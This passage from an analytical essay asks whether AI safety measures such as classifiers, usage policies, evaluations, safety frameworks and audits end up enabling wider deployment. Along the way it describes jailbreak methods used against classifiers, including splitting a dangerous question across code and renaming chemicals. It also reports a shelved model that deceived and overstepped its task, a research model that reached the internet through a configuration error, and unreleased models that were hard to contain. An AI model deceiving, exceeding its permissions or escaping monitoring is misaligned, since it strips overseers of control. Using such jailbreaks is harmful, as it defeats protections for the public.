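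Ngo offers a more general reason to distrust the thought that someone else would do the work anyway. The future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred job helps. He suggests that people choose as if they were choosing for a much larger group.

A researcher who commented on Ngo's essay described the drawbacks this can have. In early 2023, the researcher's group noticed that language models had no space to work through problems, as people do on paper. The group didn't publish anything about it, to avoid making models more capable. It got no credit for holding back, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The same researcher pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, got public attention for his warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. If that is typical, some of the most effective campaigners for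 a stronger check will be people who ignored Ellen's advice.

Joe Rogero, another sceptic, now leans somewhat towards having a few competent, safety-conscious people at the major companies, if only so that the safety movement knows what is happening there as secrecy grows. He still doubts the value of one more researcher at Anthropic.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists more direct benefits. Staff can inform decisions about deployment, and the methods they publish may make models safer at every frontier developer. The first benefit qualifies P3, because a researcher who persuades a company to delay a release has influenced how it uses its power, even though the company can overrule the next objection. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models also have few alternatives. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier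 model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities cannot match.

### Anthropic's founders

In 2025 Ellen extended his criticism to the founders of Anthropic, whom he called "moderate accelerationists". At OpenAI, several of them had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued there for making language models larger as fast as possible but delaying their release, to gain a lead and use the time to make the models safe. OpenAI nevertheless opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, and its rivals noticed. The founders left to start Anthropic, which by April 2023 was telling investors it planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available.

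Ellen acknowledges that his account is not balanced. Most of it concerns people with safety motives who built more capable models, so it supports P2 better than P4. His one claim that bears on P4 is that the founders' reputation confused the people most likely to object. If Meta had scaled up language models so quickly, he argues, the safety community would have recognised it as reckless. That is plausible, but Ellen cannot show that a united safety community would have stopped anyone in 2020, when few politicians had heard of language models.

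Ellen's critics replied that somebody would have scaled up language models eventually. By then chips would have been cheaper, so progress would have been more sudden, and the leading companies might not have cared about AI risk at all. Ellen answered that the race had also increased investment in chips, which leaves the net effect unclear. Ngo agrees with Ellen that safety researchers did a lot to speed up AI, but he thinks that language models would have arisen without OpenAI as computing power grew. He is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he objects to giving great power to people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated aims.

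### Money and national rivalry

A different reply is that safety research has little effect on the race in either direction. This reply came up in the discussion of *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026), which encourages people to found companies that sell safety products. One reader predicted that AI developers would respond to a new alignment technique (a method for making models behave as intended) by thinking "now we can race harder and keep the same risk". The reader thought the difficulty of making AI behave did much to slow its development.

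The reply in defence of the essay was that developers justify the race by citing money, national security or simply their enjoyment of building things, and that access to safety research has little to do with it. If AI stopped making obvious mistakes, rallying the public behind a pause might become slightly harder, but this would probably not change much.

The reply is persuasive for a developer that would release its model whatever the safety team found. For other developers, it confuses the motive for releasing a model, which may be money, with the hazards that can delay the release. Anthropic had commercial reasons to sell a Mythos-class model widely in April 2026, but it waited until June.

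National rivalry is a more serious difficulty for P4. If governments are so afraid of falling behind that none would accept a pause, then the safeguards did not prevent one. But P4 is easier to defend for stronger checks that are less ambitious than an international pause. For example, a government could require approval for releases in its own market without asking its rivals to do the same.

### Similar criticisms

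People often confuse the entrenchment argument with safetywashing, risk compensation, regulatory capture, and the worry that safety research makes models more capable. Each of these has a different remedy.

A developer might advertise a filter for questions about biological weapons that anyone can defeat by rewording the question. This is safetywashing, and the remedy is a filter that works. But a working filter would not satisfy someone who thinks that safeguards entrench deployment, because it would remove more of the reason for holding the model back than a broken one does. Some researchers also use "safetywashing" for sincere work that a company's interests have distorted. They still object that the work is worse than it looks, whereas someone making the entrenchment argument can accept that the work is excellent.

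Suppose a new training method makes models half as likely to misbehave, and the developer responds by taking on riskier projects until the overall danger is as high as before. This is risk compensation, which the reader of *AI safety needs startups* predicted. It requires P2 but not P4. If the method turned out to be flawed, a developer that had merely compensated could slow down again, but an entrenched developer would find this much harder because customers, investors and perhaps the law would have adapted to the faster pace.

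Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that also raised capability. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped pioneer the method, first on simple simulated tasks and later on language models. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that developers needed the method "to build a real chatbot".

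Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. With either method, obedience helps to sell the model. The discussion around *A rocket interpretability analogy* includes the point that ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly if it had been unhelpful.

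Training of this kind would increase deployment even if nobody feared the model, because it makes the product better. Fable 5's classifiers make the product slightly worse for customers, since they also catch harmless questions. They can increase deployment only by removing a reason to withhold the model, which is the effect P1 and P2 describe. The remedy for research that raises capability is to choose different research or keep the results private, but neither would change the political effect of a good classifier.

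Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. For example, a developer might persuade a legislature to make the developer's safety framework the legal standard, and the developer's former employees might then take charge of enforcing it. Limits on lobbying and on moves between companies and regulators would help with this. They would do nothing about a legislator who has never met a lobbyist but decides to spend the year on other issues after seeing several models released without an accident.

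## How classifiers and usage policies affect the scale of deployment

Classifiers are a good test of P1 and P2, the premises that a safety measure relieves a limit on deployment and that the developer then deploys more, or sooner, because Anthropic has published the overhead of its classifiers and explained at each stage how they affected the release of its Mythos-class models. Usage policies fit the argument less well, since Anthropic lost its business with the US Defense Department because it would not change one.

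### How a classifier works and what it costs

Anthropic starts with a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate many artificial requests and answers, and trains the classifier to tell which are permitted and which are forbidden.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the classifier that checked the answer could not see the request, and attackers exploited this. They could scatter the pieces of a dangerous question through a long computer program and ask the model to put them together, or tell the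 model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that checks the answer against the request as the model writes it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in the new version in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in the old one in 695,000. That is about half the rate, though the counts are small. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

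Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation required by checking in two stages. A simple first check covers every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, whose output determines whether they are blocked. The first check can tolerate many false alarms because they lead only to a closer look. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

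The first version added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer one adds about 1% and refuses 0.05%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version without probes, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a worse model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

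These figures come from Anthropic's own staff and cover only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more, and at launch they rerouted requests in just under 5% of sessions. That rate is not directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and some of the rerouted ones are dangerous. Still, broad coverage inconveniences more people than the paper's figures suggest.

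The fall in cost matters for P2. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's costs "limited the deployment viability of their system". If a safeguard adds nearly a quarter to a company's computing bill, the company might use it only on its most dangerous models, or not at all. If it adds 1%, the company can afford to use it on every model it sells. Better classifiers therefore make it cheaper, as well as safer, to release a model with safeguards.

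### Harm per use and total harm

A classifier that works could still increase total harm. Suppose that each unit of use causes 2 units of visible harm and 0.5 units of hidden harm. Visible harm is harm that people can trace to the model, such as a cyberattack that investigators link to it. Hidden harm might come from an attack that nobody links to the model, or from an AI agent's mistake that nobody notices. The developer adds a classifier that halves visible harm but doesn't reduce hidden harm.

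| Situation | Visible harm per unit | Hidden harm per unit | Units of use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 125 |
| Classifier, same use | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| Classifier, use doubles | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 150 |

Usage doubles in the last row because the example assumes that visible harm limits how much the developer deploys. Before the classifier, visible harm was 100 units, and any more would have driven away customers or provoked legislators. With the classifier, the developer can double usage before visible harm reaches 100 again, which also doubles hidden harm from 25 to 50.

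Total harm returns to 125 when use reaches about 83 units, or 1.67 times its original level. Below that level, the classifier reduces total harm. In general, if *v* is the visible harm per unit of use, *h* is the hidden harm per unit, and the classifier leaves a fraction *r* of the visible harm, the break-even growth factor is (*v* + *h*) / (*rv* + *h*).

A better classifier lets use grow more before total harm increases. If it stops 90% of visible harm, each unit of use causes only 0.7 units of harm, and use would have to grow about 3.6 times before total harm exceeded its original level. But if the developer again expands until visible harm reaches 100, use grows tenfold and total harm reaches 350. On this assumption, total harm rises whenever there is any hidden harm, and the better the classifier, the larger the rise.

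However, this is a strong assumption, because demand, price and computing capacity also limit use. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity. If use could only triple under the 90% classifier because of a chip shortage, total harm would fall from 125 to 105.

The example also treats all use as new. Some Fable 5 customers would otherwise have used an older model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers to block cyberattacks, so switching may have made misuse harder. The example leaves out the benefits of more use as well. A rise in total harm would therefore not prove that a release was a mistake.

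The matter remains unsettled because nobody has measured how much hidden harm a unit of use causes, whether the public has anything like a fixed tolerance for visible harm, or how much of the growth in use is due to safeguards. Developers count blocked requests, but a blocked request isn't necessarily a prevented attack, since the person may have meant no harm or may have found help elsewhere. When a developer opens a restricted model to the general public, use surely grows by far more than 1.67 times. The answer then depends on what the developer would have done without the classifier.

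### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it eventually wanted its users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". This required safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and Anthropic planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model.

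Anthropic repeated this condition in late May. In early June it announced it was expanding the restricted programme to around 200 organisations, as 9to5Mac (2026) reports. Fable 5 was on general sale a week later.

The biology classifier that made this possible was crude. Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model because it wanted to release Fable 5 soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It has since narrowed the classifiers and lowered the price:

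| Date (2026) | Model | Who can use it | Price per million tokens, input/output | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | $25/$125 | Restricted access |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | General public | $10/$50 | Broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | General public | $10/$50 | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted |
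| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | General public | $10/$50, with a discount on repeated input | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | General public | $8/$40 | Classifiers still reroute many cybersecurity and biology requests |

In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from public use. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the withdrawal in over 99% of cases.

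In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the original classifier had a wide safety margin, so it caught many questions that were almost certainly harmless. The new one lets Fable 5 answer most questions about symptoms and lab results. It still reroutes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

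The September change was partly a change in what Anthropic permits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new cybersecurity classifiers block 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The model is still not allowed to write code to exploit them. Finding flaws is mostly defensive work, but attackers have to find them too, so the 60% does not measure accuracy alone.

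Customers had also complained about one of the safeguards Anthropic introduced in June, a rule that it keeps their data for 30 days. Anthropic is now introducing a system that lets business customers store the data themselves. Until that is ready, it has suspended the rule for eligible customers, who can use Fable with no data retention.

All these changes make Fable useful to more people, as P2 predicts. Not all of them weaken protection, since a classifier improves when it stops mistaking a patient's question for a weapons question. But paying customers consistently push for fewer interruptions.

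By November, Anthropic was selling the same model to everyone as Fable 5.2 and only to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as protection against misuse, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Here Anthropic itself states P1 and P2. Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards reduce performance very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

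### What Anthropic would have done without classifiers

Without classifiers, Anthropic might have kept the model from the public for good, released it later, or released it unguarded.

Anthropic probably would not have withheld Mythos-class models permanently. It had said in April that it wanted to deploy them widely, and it expected other developers, including some that might be less careful, to reach the same level before long. By November OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. It scored 61% on a cybersecurity test in Anthropic's comparison, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, though each company ran different tasks. A company that withheld its best model indefinitely would have lost customers to rivals without keeping the capability out of the world for long.

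Anthropic also seems unlikely to have released a Mythos-class model without safeguards in June. It had sold Opus 4.6 without classifiers to block cyberattacks, but it had told the public that Mythos-class models needed stronger safeguards. Releasing one without them would have broken a prominent promise within two months. Anthropic might have decided differently a year later if rivals had released similar models and good classifiers had proved impossible to build.

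A later release is the most plausible alternative, and Anthropic has said something close to this. In its August post, it wrote that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards had improved much further would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". That estimate compares a crude biology classifier with a precise one, so we can't infer from it how long Anthropic would have waited with no classifiers at all. It would probably have waited longer, since it would have needed some other protection, such as vetting every customer. The company was also explaining to frustrated biologists why it had blocked their questions, which gave it a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of waiting.

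Weeks or months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. Delaying each model by three months would have kept the public about one version behind. It would also have given the organisations in the restricted programme more time to fix the flaws the models were finding, which was the purpose of the programme.

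Whether an earlier release does more harm depends on how long the developer would otherwise have waited and whether the later release would have had a classifier. Suppose the harm figures in the example above are monthly, use stays at 50, and the restricted period causes no harm. Releasing the model immediately with a classifier causes 12 × 75 = 900 units of harm over a year. If the developer would otherwise have released it without a classifier three months later, the total would have been 9 × 125 = 1,125, so the classifier reduces harm even though it brings the release forward. If the later release would have had the same classifier, the total would have been 9 × 75 = 675, so the early release does more harm. A release without a classifier would have to come almost five months later to cause as little harm as the immediate release with one.

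Anthropic's case probably lies between these two. There is good evidence that classifiers brought its releases forward, because the company stated the condition for release in advance, met it, and then cited the safeguards to explain the release. The evidence that they increased long-run use is much weaker. The price of input fell by 68% between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, and the models became much more capable. Either change would have attracted customers regardless of the safeguards.

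### Usage policies and the Defense Department

A usage policy can similarly support deployment by reassuring customers and regulators that the developer forbids the worst uses, but it can also rule out sales directly. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic limited its help with building frontier language models and at first did not tell users when it did so. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible after customers objected. Anthropic gave up little by refusing to help people build competing models, but the policy it defended against the Defense Department was far more expensive.

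Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and designate it a "supply chain risk". This legal label lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds, and Amodei described it as reserved for US adversaries.

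Amodei argued that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons because it lacks the critical judgment of trained troops. He had offered to work with the department to make AI more reliable, but it had not accepted. Tom's Hardware reports that he also objected to mass surveillance of Americans as undemocratic. As far as he knew, neither exception had slowed the armed forces' use of Claude. Anthropic later added that it did not want to take part in operational decisions, which it considered the military's job.

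Anthropic did not comply by the department's deadline. In February 2026 President Donald Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company a danger to national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, as it had threatened to do. Hegseth implied that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no legal authority to impose such a ban and promised to sue.

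Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful, finding no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The department can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

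The department's best argument concerns control. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks that the department considered authorised under the contract. The hidden limits in Fable 5 show that a developer can restrict a model without telling its users, though they came months after the designation and were unrelated to the military. A customer that depends on software in a war has reason to worry about this. But the worry would apply to any developer that keeps control of its model, and it does not explain why the department demanded that Anthropic drop these two exceptions. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the designation as the result of failed negotiations over the uses those exceptions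 cover.

The dispute is a clear counterexample to the idea that safety measures always help a developer sell more. Anthropic knew in advance that it could lose the contract by keeping the two exceptions, and it kept them. P1 fails here because the exceptions did not relieve any fear that was holding the department back, and the department preferred the model without them.

The exceptions may not have reduced military use of AI overall. Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", so a less restrictive rival could take over the work. If one did, the department could still use AI other than Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A usage policy binds only the company that writes it, while a law against the same uses would have bound every supplier. But the government that would have to enforce such a law was demanding fewer restrictions.

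## How evaluations and safety frameworks permit or prevent releases

Classifiers and usage policies apply to a model that a developer has already decided to release. Evaluations and safety frameworks come earlier and inform that decision, so they can also lead a developer to withhold a model. This makes them a harder test for P2, the premise that the developer uses a safety measure to deploy more, or sooner. They also test P3, the premise that the developer keeps the power to decide, because someone has to set the rule for release and someone can change it.

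### From a threshold to a release

Under most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests new models against the threshold, adds safeguards if a model crosses it, and then decides whether to release the model. Frameworks also commonly include conditions for halting development and plans for updating the framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

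The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
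| Threshold | OpenAI defines High and Critical levels of a dangerous ability | OpenAI |
| Test | Testers measure whether a model reaches either level | OpenAI's staff, with some outside testers |
| Safeguard | The Safety Advisory Group recommends protections | A group of OpenAI leaders |
| Release | Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee |

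OpenAI can also change the rule. In May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal requirements, that it would "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Three months later it was doing so under pressure. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time.

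OpenAI's revision was not necessarily a retreat, although rewriting a rule just as a model approaches the limit invites suspicion. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, far more than the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers. OpenAI would probably not have accepted the pause or the overhead if it only wanted a way around its own threshold.

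By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to a headline linked in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A model can therefore reach the highest threshold and still be released. Neither threshold rules out release altogether. At each one, OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Other developers did much the same in 2025, when they added protections against biological misuse and released their models.

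This supports P2. A framework turns a reason to withhold a model into a list of conditions, and a developer that meets them has a ready justification for releasing the model. But meeting the conditions requires work that a developer without a framework might have skipped.

### What developers promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting practices already in use.

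Developers received some of their lowest scores for the start of the process. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. They had also promised very little about models that escape human control, and mostly described research they hoped to do.

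The wording is even vaguer where a framework might require a developer to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. If a framework counts only the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose, then once one company releases a dangerous model, its rivals can release similar ones without breaking their own rules.

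The typical framework also assigned no one to raise objections independently. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may be stricter in practice. The comparison with nuclear power also sets a high standard for such a young industry. But outsiders have little other evidence for judging in advance whether a developer would refuse to release a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for a company's own use than as a way for others to hold it accountable.

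### How the promises change

A framework restrains a developer only while its terms remain in force. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and recorded whether each was strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, disclosed the change.

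About 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If we include these and count each one as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48%.

Developers published some account of the revision for eight of the 12 pairs. Those accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes, although they mentioned the general kind of commitment involved for about half of these. They missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. For example, an early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

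Zhu was the only human coder, and Claude models did the first pass and most of the checking. The models' coding largely matched Zhu's on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but matched less closely on whether a developer had announced a change. The finding about weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the finding about unannounced changes. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive, and people who write a changelog may emphasize additions simply because they are proud of them.

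Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed more in its 2026 revision than any other framework in the sample did in a single revision. Version 2.2 contained 69 commitments. In version 3.0, 56 of them were weaker, gone or in another document, 4 were stronger, and 9 were materially the same. Anthropic also added 26 commitments. It has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. Zhu found that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, a change its announcement did not identify. A developer might use such a list to decide where to set its next threshold.

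The announcement explained at length why Anthropic had loosened its unilateral commitments, meaning those that do not depend on what rivals do. A promise to pause is the most demanding of these, since a company that stops alone lets its competitors move ahead. Loosening can range from softening a verb to deleting a promise, so the counts do not establish how far Anthropic is still bound to pause. Anthropic has recently described slowing down as an option. In November, a spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

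Revision is sometimes sensible, because developers wrote the first frameworks before they knew much about the models these would govern. But if a developer quietly loosens a promise, people may go on trusting the original version, which can then still relieve the fears that P1 covers.

### Audits that make buyers more confident

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to a developer's confidential information, including model internals, company records and interviews with staff. The auditors would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many details should remain secret and outsiders are right to distrust a company's assessment of itself.

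The paper lists "more confident investment in and deployment of frontier AI", especially in high-stakes sectors, among the benefits of auditing, and says that the present lack of scrutiny inhibits confident deployment. These claims are very close to P1 and P2, but the paper offers them as reasons in favour of auditing. For example, a hospital that will not buy a model because it cannot verify the developer's safety claims might buy it after a favourable audit.

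Such a sale is a good outcome if the audit is right, since the hospital gets a useful model with safeguards that someone has checked. An audit's reliability depends on its depth, which Brundage and colleagues divide into four levels. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Buyers and investors may not distinguish much between the levels, in which case early audits would produce more confidence than they justify.

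An auditor also could not block a release under this proposal. If it reached an unfavourable conclusion, the developer would decide what to do. Pressure would come from others, such as insurers who refused to cover the company or government departments that bought only audited models. That pressure could be considerable, provided auditors are willing to give bad news to the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors, and new ways of paying for audits.

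### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 an evaluation did prevent a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

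The model had done poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task. These faults are especially dangerous in a model that people buy to work unsupervised.

This is good evidence against P2 as a general rule. The tests gave OpenAI a reason to deploy less, and the company acted on it. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, followed by two more GPT-6 models, so it still had a new flagship to sell. Refusing would have been much harder if its best product had been a year old and a rival had just overtaken it.

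OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks after it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra on an unspecified day in October. Customers went about two months between flagships, roughly as long as Anthropic's customers waited between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. By then OpenAI itself was describing the episode as a delay. According to EconoTimes's summary of the company's 18 November account, OpenAI had put off some releases, GPT-6.1 Astra's among them, because its safety standards required further work. OpenAI also said that its stricter demands for evidence slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

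The delay had value even though it was short. OpenAI kept a deceptive model from a very large number of users, and if GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better, the tests served their purpose. A check can also be temporary. When a drug regulator sends back an application, the company often fixes the problem and wins approval later, but it cannot end the delay by itself. OpenAI could have ended its own delay at any time, so its decision showed real restraint but was a weaker check than a regulator's.

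Holding back a release also does not slow development by itself. OpenAI could work on GPT-6.2 while GPT-6.1 stayed in the laboratory. If it delayed every model by six weeks, the public would always be six weeks behind, but the models would improve just as fast. A pause in training slows development more directly. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause was short, but it applied to the next generation of models as well as the current one.

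Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. For Jackson, at least, OpenAI's voluntary refusal to release the model strengthened the case for having someone outside the company decide.

### Models that stay inside the company

Two months later, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, according to the sources. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.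 The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show how common each view is, but neither company denied the problem in its reply.

Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model that employees use every day is still deployed, though to fewer users, so withholding it from the public would not stop deployment.

Keeping a model inside the company almost eliminates the danger of criminals using it, because they would have to steal it or get a job there. It does much less to protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. At OpenAI, a model that passes the review for internal use can reach the internet and company systems, according to EconoTimes. It may also help build its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some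 of the industry's most shocking safety incidents.

Internal use also changes who benefits from a model and who knows about its faults. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, unavailable to other mathematicians, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Customers and independent researchers find many of the faults in public models, but they cannot do this for a model they never see. Mills reports a possible middle course, in which the frontier model stays inside the company and outsiders get access through products for particular fields, such as science.

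If a company stopped training, it would have no stronger model that people could misuse or that it could lose control of. It would also give up the benefits of such a model and the chance to learn from it, and its rivals might continue training.

A stronger check that applied only to releases, such as a law requiring approval beforehand, would not cover a model that the company never releases, and might even encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards during development at the Critical level, though the company again decides whether they are sufficient.

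The employees who have these doubts don't make the release decisions. Researchers and other staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases.

### What a refusal requires

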